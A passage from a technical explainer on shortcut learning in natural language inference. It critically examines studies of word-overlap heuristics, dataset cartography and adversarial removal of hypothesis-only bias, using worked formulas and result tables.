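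Finally, 30,000 examples from thirty templates contain much less information than 30,000 separately written ones. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, worked out what this does to the scores. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets example $i$ right and 0 if not. Across training runs, the variance of its accuracy on $N$ examples is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

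A model's test score varies between training runs partly because examples flip between right and wrong independently, which mostly cancels out in a large test set, and partly because examples flip together. Over ten BERT runs, the standard deviation of the overall HANS score was 1.51 points, compared with 0.24 on MNLI. Independent flips alone would have given 0.10 on HANS, so nearly all of the instability there comes from the model changing its answer to many similar sentences at once.

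Zhou and colleagues still consider such sets good evaluation tools if researchers report several runs and both parts of the variance. Researchers often use HANS to show that a debiasing method improves a model, but a 20-point gain on non-entailed overlap pairs in one run could come from a change of random seed alone.

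## Do models lean on word overlap more when the data are unfamiliar?

HANS sentences look unlike MNLI's and also have full word overlap, so we can't tell from a low HANS score whether unfamiliar data alone make a model rely more on the lexical overlap heuristic. Adila and Kang studied this question in a short paper for the 2021 NeurIPS workshop "I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better!"

They expected most unfamiliar examples to stay hard for a model throughout training, and most test examples from the familiar dataset to become easy. They also expected the model to rely more on shortcuts when judging unfamiliar examples. Such examples share fewer general regularities with the training set, so the model has fewer other patterns to use.

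### Maps of easy and hard examples

To decide which examples are hard, Adila and Kang used dataset cartography, a method for sorting training examples by how a model learns them. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, devised it. After each pass through the training data, or *epoch*, they record the probability $p^{(e)}$ that the model gives to an example's correct label. *Confidence* is the mean of these probabilities over $E$ epochs, and *variability* is their standard deviation:

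$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p^{(e)} \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p^{(e)}-\hat\mu\right)^2}$$

Here are three invented examples over three epochs.

| Probability of the correct label after epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | easy-to-learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | ambiguous |
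| 0.05, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | hard-to-learn |

In the middle row, the squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.09 and 0. Their average is 0.06, and its square root is 0.24. The regions have no fixed borders, and researchers usually take the most extreme quarter or third of the examples.

Most of SNLI is easy for RoBERTa-large to learn. Hard-to-learn examples often have wrong labels, and the ambiguous ones are the most useful for generalisation. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only the most ambiguous third of SNLI, it scored 92.2 per cent on SNLI's test set, compared with 92.0 per cent after training on the full dataset. On a separate, hand-written set of NLI problems, it scored 63.5 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent.

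Adila and Kang made such maps for test data as well. A model never trains on test examples, so "hard-to-learn" there means only that the model kept giving the correct label a low probability. The maps also change slowly because they are computed over all epochs so far. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 for two epochs and 0.9 for the next six, the example ends with a confidence of 0.7 and a variability of 0.35. It will look ambiguous, although the model got it right in each of the last six epochs.

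### The experiment

They trained RoBERTa with a single random seed and tested it on three combinations of data.

| Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, matched development set | WNLI training set |
| MNLI | MNLI, matched development set | RTE development set |
| RTE | RTE development set | WNLI training set |

Training continued until training-set error settled at around 0.02, which took 8 epochs on MNLI and 50 on the much smaller RTE. The overlap heuristic applies to few RTE pairs, so the main results are for the model trained on MNLI and tested on WNLI as unfamiliar data.

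They measured overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", all four different words of the hypothesis (the, actor, paid, judge) are in the premise:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{4}{4} = 1$$

With the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", the overlap is also 1, but the hypothesis follows. Adila and Kang would mark this pair as *supporting* the heuristic and the first as *contradicting* it.

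The correlation between word overlap and the model's confidence in the correct label was calculated after each epoch, for all examples together and for each label separately. Only the separate correlations are informative. If a model treats overlap as a sign of entailment, greater overlap raises its confidence in the correct label on entailed pairs and lowers it on the others, so the two effects largely cancel when the labels are pooled.

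### Opposite patterns in training and unfamiliar data

In the training maps, pairs that contradict the heuristic either stayed in the hard-to-learn region or moved towards the ambiguous one, as one would expect if the model learns the heuristic early and the exceptions late, if at all. The 100 BERT runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* are consistent with this. Every run got the same 526 of MNLI's 9,815 development examples wrong, and some of those are non-entailed pairs with high overlap. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis is "Ca'daan kept his word to Gray Cloud and borrowed Whitebelly from his uncle", and eleven of its twelve distinct words are in the premise.

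On WNLI, the pairs that stayed hard were those that *support* the word-overlap heuristic. Adila and Kang conjecture that unfamiliar data reverse which kinds of example a model finds hard in training.

Adila and Kang found low correlations between word overlap and confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar data when they pooled the labels. Among entailed pairs, however, the WNLI correlation kept rising over the epochs and ended far from the other two, which stayed close together. They interpret this as confirming that models are more prone to use the overlap heuristic on unfamiliar data, though they plot the correlations without giving the values.

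The two findings are hard to reconcile. The heuristic gives the right answer on pairs that support it, so if RoBERTa had relied more on word overlap for WNLI, it would have labelled these pairs "entailment" and they would have been easy. Since they stayed hard, the model must have kept predicting another label.

Word overlap can become more strongly correlated with the probability a model gives to "entailment" without deciding the model's answers. Suppose RoBERTa gives "entailment" a probability of 0.1 for entailed pairs with slightly less than full overlap and 0.3 for those with full overlap. The correlation will be strong, but the model will get both kinds of pair wrong.

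### Why WNLI is a poor place to measure overlap

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best known is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) turned these sentences into NLI pairs for the *GLUE* benchmark by replacing the pronoun with each possible referent.

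| Hypothesis | Overlap | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The city councilmen feared violence. | 5/5 = 1 | entailed |
| The demonstrators feared violence. | 4/4 = 1 | not entailed |

Overlap is close to 1 for nearly every WNLI pair, whatever its label, because the whole hypothesis, including the referent, comes from the premise. Where overlap is below 1, the cause is presumably trivial, such as "Bob's" replacing "his" when the premise has only "Bob". A correlation can be large even when the range of overlap is this narrow and the differences are this trivial. WNLI's training set is also small, with 634 pairs split evenly between the labels, so the correlation for entailed pairs is based on about 320 of them.

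Near-copies may also mislead a model into rejecting a true hypothesis, the opposite of the overlap heuristic's error. In ordinary NLI data, when a hypothesis changes only one word of the premise, that word often makes it false. One SNLI pair in *Looking at the Overlooked* changes "two men in wheelchairs" to "two women in wheelchairs" and keeps the rest. RoBERTa might treat WNLI's replacement of a pronoun with a noun as the same kind of change and reject the hypothesis. This would explain why entailed WNLI pairs stayed hard, but nobody seems to have tested it.

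A simpler explanation is that WNLI was very difficult for models of that period, whatever shortcut they used. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten the majority-class baseline on it, although people did very well. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that systems reached 90.4 per cent later that year, but only with extra training data made for the task. Adila and Kang's model had trained on MNLI or RTE, with no special training on pronouns. Its low confidence on WNLI may just mean that it couldn't work out what the pronouns referred to.

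Adila and Kang also do not explain how they matched MNLI's three labels to WNLI's two. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, point out that a three-label model answering at random is biased towards non-entailment on a two-label test. If RoBERTa spreads its probability evenly, an entailed pair gets a confidence of one third, while a non-entailed pair gets two thirds if the researchers add up neutral and contradiction. Entailed pairs would then look harder even if the model had no preference. Mismatching the two datasets' label numbers would flip the map completely. Nothing in Adila and Kang's paper suggests that this happened, but the complete reversal in their results is a good reason to check.

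Finally, it isn't clear that WNLI is unfamiliar in the way Adila and Kang intended. They describe it as taken from fiction books, and Wang and colleagues also list fiction books as its domain in a summary table. But in their full description, Wang and colleagues mention fiction books only as the source of the small evaluation set. The training set, which Adila and Kang used, consists of sentences that experts wrote by hand to defeat simple statistical methods. In any case, MNLI includes fiction too. The main difference between the two datasets is therefore sentence structure, which also determines WNLI's word overlap.

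### One run and an uncontrolled comparison

Using a single seed is a serious weakness here because reliance on overlap varies so much between runs, as the 100 BERT runs showed on HANS. The maps are steadier across seeds. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that confidence and variability each had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs. But they measured this on the training set of WinoGrande, a common-sense dataset, so maps of unfamiliar test data may not be as stable.

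Adila and Kang call their evidence preliminary and warn that some other variable may produce the correlation between overlap and confidence. To address this, they propose repeating the measurement on random subsets, which would show whether the correlation depends on a few unusual pairs. But it wouldn't remove a confounder like WNLI's sentence structure, which every random subset would share. It would be better to vary the overlap while keeping sentence structure and difficulty the same, in both familiar and unfamiliar data, and to repeat the training with several seeds.

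Some obvious alternatives to overlap seem unimportant, at least on SNLI. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with ten seeds each and tried to predict the position of 3,647 examples on the map from properties such as length, word rarity and grammatical complexity. Together, these properties explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in either confidence or variability. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted confidence better. Toborek and colleagues did not test overlap, which depends on both sentences.

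Adila and Kang's study gives some reason to think that overlap and confidence are related differently in WNLI than in MNLI. It does not establish that unfamiliarity causes the difference, or that the model used the overlap heuristic more.

### Overlap on a more varied unfamiliar dataset

SNLI is a better test because its examples range from no overlap to full overlap under both labels. *Looking at the Overlooked* trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with three seeds each, then sorted all of SNLI by the overlap measure that Adila and Kang used.

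| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0, under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

Both models accept almost any hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words. One new word in a long hypothesis is enough to stop this, and it raises RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 17.6 to 92.7 per cent. The models also wrongly reject many entailed hypotheses that share few words with the premise, which the researchers call the *reverse bias*. Some of these errors must occur because the pairs are harder. For example, a model has to recognise several paraphrases at once to see that young people playing poker at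 a table are "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface".

Overlap therefore matters on unfamiliar data, but the table doesn't show that it matters *more* there, and a rough comparison suggests it doesn't. BERT-base scored 82.5 per cent on the non-entailed, high-overlap MNLI pairs that Joshi and colleagues used, and 83.0 per cent on SNLI pairs in almost the same overlap range. The two sets are not quite equivalent, because Joshi's includes pairs with full overlap and the SNLI figure excludes them. Still, errors did not obviously increase on the unfamiliar data.

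The full-overlap row also makes Adila and Kang's result more puzzling. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI got 99.7 per cent of the entailed pairs in that row right, and WNLI pairs belong in or near it. Judging by the SNLI results, the WNLI pairs that support the heuristic should have been the easiest of all.

Bhargava and colleagues ran a related test on MNLI training pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence. They garbled 30 per cent of the content words by inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting characters. This reduces the overlap a model can detect, so a model that relied on overlap should have answered "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 12 to 36 points and accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 29. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the models relied on whatever overlap was left. It seems at least as likely that the models tend to answer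 "entailment" when they can't interpret the text.

How much a shortcut matters may also depend on which unfamiliar dataset researchers use. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models by accuracy on several unfamiliar datasets and, separately, by how little they relied on five known shortcuts. Kendall's τ between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 for a dataset of news questions, 0.09 for Natural Questions and 0.70 for the models' ordinary in-distribution test. The team attributes this partly to unfamiliar datasets having the same shortcuts as the training data, so that relying on a shortcut can raise a model's score.

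## Can a model be trained to ignore the clues?

Adding HANS-style examples to MNLI fixed some of BERT's errors, but researchers first had to know the shortcut and write examples in which it fails. Belinkov and colleagues wanted to train on SNLI unchanged, without anyone having to list its clues. They argue that new datasets are expensive and may introduce new artefacts, and that it is hard to filter out easy examples and still have enough training data. They aimed for better *transfer*, meaning that a model trained on SNLI should label other NLI datasets more accurately.

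### A letter that marks every true pair

They begin with a toy dataset in which the sentences are strings of letters. A premise entails a hypothesis if and only if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends in "c".

| Training premise and hypothesis | Test premise and hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a, ac | a, a | entailed |
| b, bc | b, b | entailed |
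| a, b | a, b | not entailed |
| b, a | b, a | not entailed |

A model can fit the training data perfectly either by comparing the first letters or by ignoring the premise and looking for a "c". Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to maximise $\log p(y \mid P, H)$, where $p(y \mid P, H)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$ for premise $P$ and hypothesis $H$. It does not distinguish between the two rules, because both give every correct label a probability of 1. The test data contain no "c", so a model that looks for one answers "not entailed" every time and scores 50 per cent.

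### Predicting the premise

Belinkov and colleagues therefore reverse the problem and estimate how probable the premise is, given the hypothesis and the label. Suppose the hypothesis is "ac" and the label is "entailed". Someone who knows the first-letter rule can tell that the premise is "a", but someone who knows only that "c" goes with "entailed" has to guess.

For real sentences, this probability is very hard to estimate directly, because the premise could be any sentence at all. Bayes' rule expresses it through the quantity that an NLI model already computes:

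$$p(P \mid H, y) = \frac{p(y \mid P, H)\; p(P \mid H)}{p(y \mid H)}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H)$$

The team treats the last term as a constant, on the assumption that the two sentences are independent when the label is unknown. What remains to maximise is

$$\log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H)$$

This is the ordinary training objective minus the credit that a model could earn from the hypothesis alone. The toy data show the effect. Suppose that "a" and "b" are equally likely premises, and calculate $p(y \mid H)$ by averaging the model's answers over both. For the premise "a", the hypothesis "ac" and the label "entailed", the figures are:

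| Rule the model follows | Probability of "entailed" with premise "a" | Average over both premises | Resulting probability of premise "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "c" means entailed | 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 1 × ½ ÷ 1 = ½ |
| same first letter means entailed | 1 | (1 + 0)/2 = ½ | 1 × ½ ÷ ½ = 1 |

The ordinary objective rates the two rules equally, while the new one prefers the first-letter rule.

The assumption that premise and hypothesis are independent does not hold for SNLI, because workers wrote each hypothesis for a particular caption. The hypothesis "A woman is playing Jenga" makes a caption about a table game much more likely than one about a surfer. This matters little where the probability of the premise given the hypothesis drops out of the objective, since that term doesn't depend on the model's weights. It matters more if random premises are used to estimate $p(y \mid H)$.

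### An adversary inside the model

Belinkov and colleagues propose two methods for the remaining problem of estimating $p(y \mid H)$. Both modify InferSent, which has one *encoder* that turns the premise into a vector, another for the hypothesis, and a classifier that combines the vectors to predict a label.

Method 1 attaches a small hypothesis-only classifier to the hypothesis encoder. This extra classifier tries to predict the label from the hypothesis vector, while the encoder tries to produce vectors from which it can't. Training therefore has two objectives:

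$$\max_\theta\; \big[\log p_{\text{both}} - \alpha \log p_{\text{hyp}}\big] \qquad\qquad \max_\phi\; \beta \log p_{\text{hyp}}$$

Here $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that the NLI model gives the correct label using both sentences, and $p_{\text{hyp}}$ is the probability that the extra classifier gives it using the hypothesis vector alone. The NLI model has weights $\theta$, and the extra classifier has weights $\phi$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the model is trained to keep clues to the label out of the hypothesis vector, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the extra classifier is trained to find them. The team notes that $\beta$ may also scale the signal that reaches the encoder.

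*Gradient reversal* combines both objectives in one round of training. A neural network learns from its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to improve the output. The training program computes the gradient backwards, from the output towards the input. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the extra classifier. It passes its input through unchanged on the way forward, but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. The extra classifier's weights therefore change to predict the label better, while the encoder's weights change to make that prediction worse. The technique comes from work on adapting models to new domains, where the extra classifier predicts which domain an example came from. That use requires a domain label for each example, but Method 1 needs only the NLI labels.

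The method depends on the two classifiers sharing an encoder. If a separate network estimated $p(y \mid H)$, the estimate would not depend on the NLI model's weights, so subtracting it would not change how that model trains. Method 1 can only work by changing what the encoder passes on. In the toy data, the encoder can drop the "c" without harm, because the letter carries no other information. In SNLI, "sleeping" is a clue to contradiction, but it is also what the hypothesis asserts. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) argue in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* that a hypothesis-only model may use information that the full task also needs, so removing it from the encoder can hurt. They prefer methods such as product of experts, which change how much each training example counts.

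### Random premises

Method 2 has no extra classifier. It estimates $p(y \mid H)$ by averaging the model's own answers over different premises, as in the toy calculation. For a fraction $\alpha$ of the training pairs, the program replaces the premise with a random one, $P'$, from another example and keeps the hypothesis and label:

$$\max_\theta\; \big[(1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{real}} - \alpha \log p_{\text{swap}}\big] \qquad\qquad \max_\phi\; \beta \log p_{\text{swap}}$$

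Here $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{swap}}$ are the model's probabilities for the original label given the real premise and the random premise, respectively. The symbol $\phi$ now stands for the weights of the model's own classifier.

If the model still gives the original label after the swap, it probably got that label from the hypothesis, and the reversed gradient discourages the hypothesis encoder from passing on whatever revealed the label. The gradient does not reach the premise encoder, because a random premise gives it nothing reliable to learn from. Real and random pairs go through the same classifier, even though training then pushes it both to use the clues and to do without them. The team chose this because a separate classifier might train badly and miss clues that are still there.

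The swap does not always change the correct label. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues credit a reviewer with pointing out that a neutral pair may well stay neutral in their companion paper on the same two methods, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019). Elazar's team found that most swapped SNLI pairs are neutral, so Method 2 often penalises a correct answer for the third of SNLI pairs that were neutral to begin with.

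There is also a mistake in the derivation. The program does not compute the logarithm of an average over premises, but the average of the logarithms. Belinkov and colleagues present the second quantity as a lower bound on the first, after the minus sign. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the inequality runs the other way:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{P'}\,p(y \mid P', H) \;\le\; -\mathbb{E}_{P'}\log p(y \mid P', H)$$

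If the label has probability 0.9 with one random premise and 0.1 with another, the left side is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ and the right side is $(0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20$. Method 2 therefore maximises an upper bound, which does not guarantee that the quantity below it rises. The right side can grow without limit if the label's probability approaches zero for a single random premise. This may be one reason why the method was unstable.

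### The toy result

The toy training and test sets have 1,000 examples each. An ordinary model learned the training set perfectly but scored 50 per cent on the test set. The team confirmed that its answers followed the "c".

Method 1 also scored 50 per cent when $\beta$ was 1 or below, for every value of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 5. When $\beta$ was 3.5 or above, every value of $\alpha$ gave 100 per cent on both the training and test sets. Method 2 could also reach 100 per cent, but it needed a larger $\beta$, and with too many random premises it could not learn even the training set.

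So gradient reversal can make a model ignore a clue and learn the real rule, at least when the clue is a separate symbol with no meaning. For real datasets, the team first tried values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1, a range in which Method 1 had no effect on the toy data. They suggest that the toy problem may need higher values because it is so clear-cut.

### From SNLI to twelve other test sets

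The team trained InferSent on SNLI in the ordinary way and with each method, then tested it on twelve sets. Ten come from the other nine datasets that Poliak and colleagues had studied, with MNLI's matched and mismatched halves counted separately. The remaining two are Gururangan's Hard subset of SNLI and a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark. Wang and colleagues made the diagnostic set by editing natural sentences into about 1,100 pairs. They used each sentence of a pair once as premise and once as hypothesis to limit superficial clues.

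| Test set | Ordinary training | Change with Method 1 | Change with Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 52.48% | +6.51 | +12.94 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 38.50% | +1.99 | +4.71 |
| SICK | 25.64% | +1.80 | +31.11 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 47.57% | +1.67 | −3.91 |
| FN+ | 50.87% | +1.61 | +6.16 |
| MNLI, matched | 45.86% | +1.38 | −2.10 |
| DPR | 49.86% | +1.10 | −0.45 |
| MPE | 57.65% | +0.45 | −5.30 |
| JOCI | 41.50% | +0.24 | −1.87 |
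| Add-one RTE | 66.15% | 0.00 | +17.31 |
| SciTail | 58.14% | −0.47 | −7.06 |
| SNLI, Hard | 68.02% | −1.75 | −12.42 |

Method 1 improved accuracy on nine of the twelve test sets, but the gain exceeded two points only on SPR. Method 2 produced much larger gains on five test sets and reduced accuracy on the other seven.

Both methods lowered accuracy on SNLI's own test set, where the ordinary model scored 84.22 per cent. The average drop was 1.11 points for Method 1 and 11.19 for Method 2. These are averages because the team chose different settings for each test set, and so had a different model for each. Some loss is to be expected, since the clues do predict the labels in SNLI.

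Because the toy problem had needed strong settings, the team also tried Method 1 with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 1.5 and 5. Accuracy again rose on nine test sets. The gain on SICK grew from 1.80 to 10.95 points and the gain on FN+ from 1.61 to 5.44. SciTail went from a small loss to a gain of 2.68 points, while JOCI went from a slight gain to a loss of 2.21. Accuracy on SNLI fell by 1.82 points. The team did not try stronger settings for Method 2 because its accuracy had already dropped sharply at the weaker ones.

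### Do SNLI's clues work elsewhere?

Belinkov and colleagues expected the methods to help most where the target dataset has no artefacts, or different ones from SNLI's. To identify these datasets, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on each of the others. It scored below the majority rate on all of them except MNLI, where it scored about 10 points above but still did about a fifth worse than a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI itself. SNLI and MNLI therefore share some of their clues, as expected of two datasets made by nearly the same procedure.

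Wang and colleagues did much the same for their diagnostic set. A hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 32.7 per cent there after training on SNLI and 36.4 per cent after training on MNLI, both close to chance. They conclude that the set does not suffer from such artefacts, though the test shows only that the clues the classifier learned from SNLI and MNLI do not work on it.

Clues from language models transfer better. Proebsting and Poliak found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did well on those from another but much worse on SNLI, which may mean that the language models produce similar stylistic patterns.

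A classifier can also score below the majority rate without any difference in artefacts. SNLI's labels are evenly balanced, so a classifier trained on it will tend to spread its answers over all three labels, which lowers accuracy on a dataset where one label dominates. On SPR, however, SNLI's clues seem to be actively misleading. The classifier trained on SNLI did over 50 per cent worse there than one trained on SPR, which scores 86.6 per cent. Its accuracy was therefore below 44 per cent, whether the drop is in percentage points or a proportion. Random guessing among three labels would get about 55 per cent, because two of the three answers count as "not entailed" and 65 per cent of the pairs have that label. Method 1 helped most on SPR.

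The MNLI results also fit the team's expectation, since MNLI shares some of SNLI's clues and both methods made little difference or did harm there. The SciTail results don't fit, because Method 1 helped only at the stronger settings even though SNLI's clues don't work there either.

The team also tested whether their methods give a model a better start when some labelled data from the new dataset are available. They trained models on SNLI, then continued training on increasing amounts of MNLI or SICK. On MNLI, the two methods had little or no advantage over ordinary SNLI training. On SICK, they did better in most cases, especially with very little new data. But the ordinary model started at 25.64 per cent on SICK, worse than random guessing among three labels, which left a lot of room for improvement.

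### How much of the gain is real?

For each test set, Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy on that dataset's own development set. With six values each for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they were picking the best of 36 models using labelled examples of the supposedly unfamiliar data. The best of 36 would often beat a single ordinary model even if the method did nothing. A developer with no labelled data from the new source could not choose settings this way.

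This problem affects the MNLI and GLUE results less. The team tuned on one half of MNLI and tested on the other, and tuned on MNLI for the GLUE diagnostic set. Method 1 gained between 1.4 and 2 points on these three. The gain on the diagnostic set is about 22 of its 1,100 pairs.

Tuning on the target dataset also favours models that learn its most common label. The totals below add Method 2's five gains to the ordinary scores. The majority rates come from Poliak and colleagues, except for the diagnostic set, where Wang and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the pairs are entailed.

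| Test set | Ordinary training | Method 2 | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.64% | 56.75% | 56.87% |
| SPR | 52.48% | 65.42% | 65.44% |
| FN+ | 50.87% | 57.03% | 57.48% |
| Add-one RTE | 66.15% | 83.46% | 85.27% |
| GLUE diagnostic | 38.50% | 43.21% | 42% |

All five totals are close to the majority rate, and four are just below it. On SICK, the 0.12-point difference is about six of the 4,927 test pairs. The simplest explanation is that the chosen models gave nearly every pair the same label. Giving every pair the most common label, without reading either sentence, would have done as well, so these gains are not evidence that Method 2 made the model better at comparing sentences.

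The Add-one RTE results provide further evidence that this happened. The model the team chose for that dataset scored 34.59 per cent on SNLI, 49.63 points below the ordinary model. Always giving the most common label would score 34.28 per cent, so the chosen model had evidently stopped doing the task.

The other four models did not collapse on SNLI. The one chosen for FN+ still scored 83.78 per cent there, and the one for SICK scored 75.29. If they gave nearly every example in their target datasets the same label, they did so only on unfamiliar sentences. A count of each model's answers would show whether this happened, but Belinkov and colleagues don't give one. Method 2 also doesn't always drift towards the most common label. On JOCI, choosing that label every time would have raised accuracy from 41.50 to 57.26 per cent, and tuning should have picked any setting that achieved this, but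 accuracy fell to 39.63.

Method 1's totals don't match the majority rates in this way, and they fall below those rates on seven of the twelve test sets. On SICK, its best result is 36.59 per cent, with the stronger settings, against a majority rate of 56.87. Method 1's gains may still come partly from label balance. *Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the three recast datasets, reports that 65 per cent of SPR pairs and 57 per cent of FN+ pairs are not entailed. On such data, any training that makes a model answer "entailment" less often is likely to raise its score, whether or not the model has stopped using clues. In DPR, by contrast, the two labels are equally common, so a shift towards one label gains nothing. Method 1 reached 50.96 per cent there, about the same as random guessing.

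The ordinary model's scores are unstable too. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, using the same kind of model, the same training data and the original team's code.

| Test set | Ordinary InferSent, Belinkov and colleagues | Ordinary InferSent, Stacey and colleagues |
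|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.64% | 50.61% |
| SPR | 52.48% | 30.35% |
| FN+ | 50.87% | 38.43% |
| SciTail | 58.14% | 47.98% |
| MNLI, matched | 45.86% | 53.38% |
| SNLI | 84.22% | 83.29% |

The two models are within a point of each other on SNLI and up to 25 points apart elsewhere. A gain of one or two points from a single run means little against differences of that size. However, the largest gain did recur when Stacey and colleagues trained with one adversary, as in Method 1, and accuracy on SPR rose by 10.3 points. But their ordinary model had scored only 30.35 per cent there, below the roughly 35 per cent it would have got by always answering "entailed", and the improved model was still 25 points below the majority rate.

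SNLI's Hard subset ought to be the fairest test because it has the same captions, crowd and labelling rules as the training data, and its most common label can't be much more frequent than the others. A model that had only stopped relying on clues should lose accuracy on Easy examples and gain on Hard ones. Instead, Method 1 lost 1.75 points on Hard, or 4.21 with stronger settings, and Method 2 lost 12.42. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that Hard may still contain artefacts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the loss to the removal of useful information from the encoder. Their explanation better fits the large drop under Method 2, which also did worse on SNLI as a whole.

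Stacey and colleagues got a different result. Over ten training runs, one adversary raised accuracy on Hard by 1.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.07). It is therefore unclear whether Method 1 helps or harms slightly on Hard, but neither team found a large improvement.

### Do the clues leave the encoder?

If Method 1 works as intended, the hypothesis vector should no longer reveal the label. The extra classifier does fail by the end of training, but the encoder may only have learned to defeat that particular classifier. In the companion paper, Belinkov and colleagues therefore froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its vectors.

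After Method 1, the new classifier did almost as well as a hypothesis-only model trained normally, so the clues were still in the vectors. Elazar and Goldberg had earlier found that demographic information, such as age and gender, also remained in representations of text after adversarial training meant to remove it.

A classifier on top of an encoder with random weights scored 63.26 per cent on SNLI hypotheses, compared with 34.28 per cent for always guessing the most common label. Because the encoder had learned nothing, the information must come from its input word vectors, which were pretrained on a large amount of general text and stay fixed during NLI training. Even a random mixture of these vectors preserves enough information about the words for a classifier to detect the clues. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that future work should apply adversarial training to the word vectors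 as well.

Method 2 removed more. With strong settings, the new classifier scored below its result on the random encoder, but the model's NLI accuracy fell as well. For the versions that did best on SNLI's validation set, the scores were:

| Training | SNLI test | SNLI Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.22% | 68.02% |
| Method 1 | 83.56% | 66.27% |
| Method 2 | 78.30% | 55.60% |

Method 1 therefore barely reduces NLI accuracy but leaves the clues in place, while Method 2 removes some of the clues but also part of the model's ability.

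The companion paper also reports how often the model predicts contradiction when the hypothesis contains each of ten give-away words for that label. With one setting of Method 2, that rate fell for all ten words, by 43 per cent for "Nobody" and 53 per cent for "sleeping". But with a stronger setting, the rate for "sleeping" rose by 81 per cent. Method 1 changed most of the rates only slightly, raising some and lowering others.

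These figures are hard to trust because the ordinary model's rates are implausibly low. All 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions, but the model's rate for the word is 0.42, which, taken literally, would mean it got more than half of them wrong. Yet it is right on 84 per cent of SNLI overall, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, InferSent scored 97 per cent where the clues point to the correct label. The team takes the low rates as a sign that give-away words may not affect NLI models much, but it seems more likely that the table measures something other than what is described.

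Stacey and colleagues showed why a single adversary fails. At the end of adversarial training, before the encoder was frozen, a separate classifier not used in that training could still predict the label from the hypothesis vector 58 per cent of the time. The vector still contained the clues, although the adversary could not detect them. They therefore trained the encoder against several adversaries at once, because it is harder to hide the same information from all of them. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on it and reported the best score.

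| Adversaries during training | Best new classifier, vectors of 256 numbers | Best new classifier, vectors of 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 66% |
| 1 | 44% | 62% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 57% |
| 20 | 44% | 53% |

A single adversary removes most of the clues from small vectors but very few from vectors of the size InferSent uses. Larger vectors can hold more information, so they need more adversaries. Even with 20 adversaries, the best new classifier scored 19 points above the majority rate.

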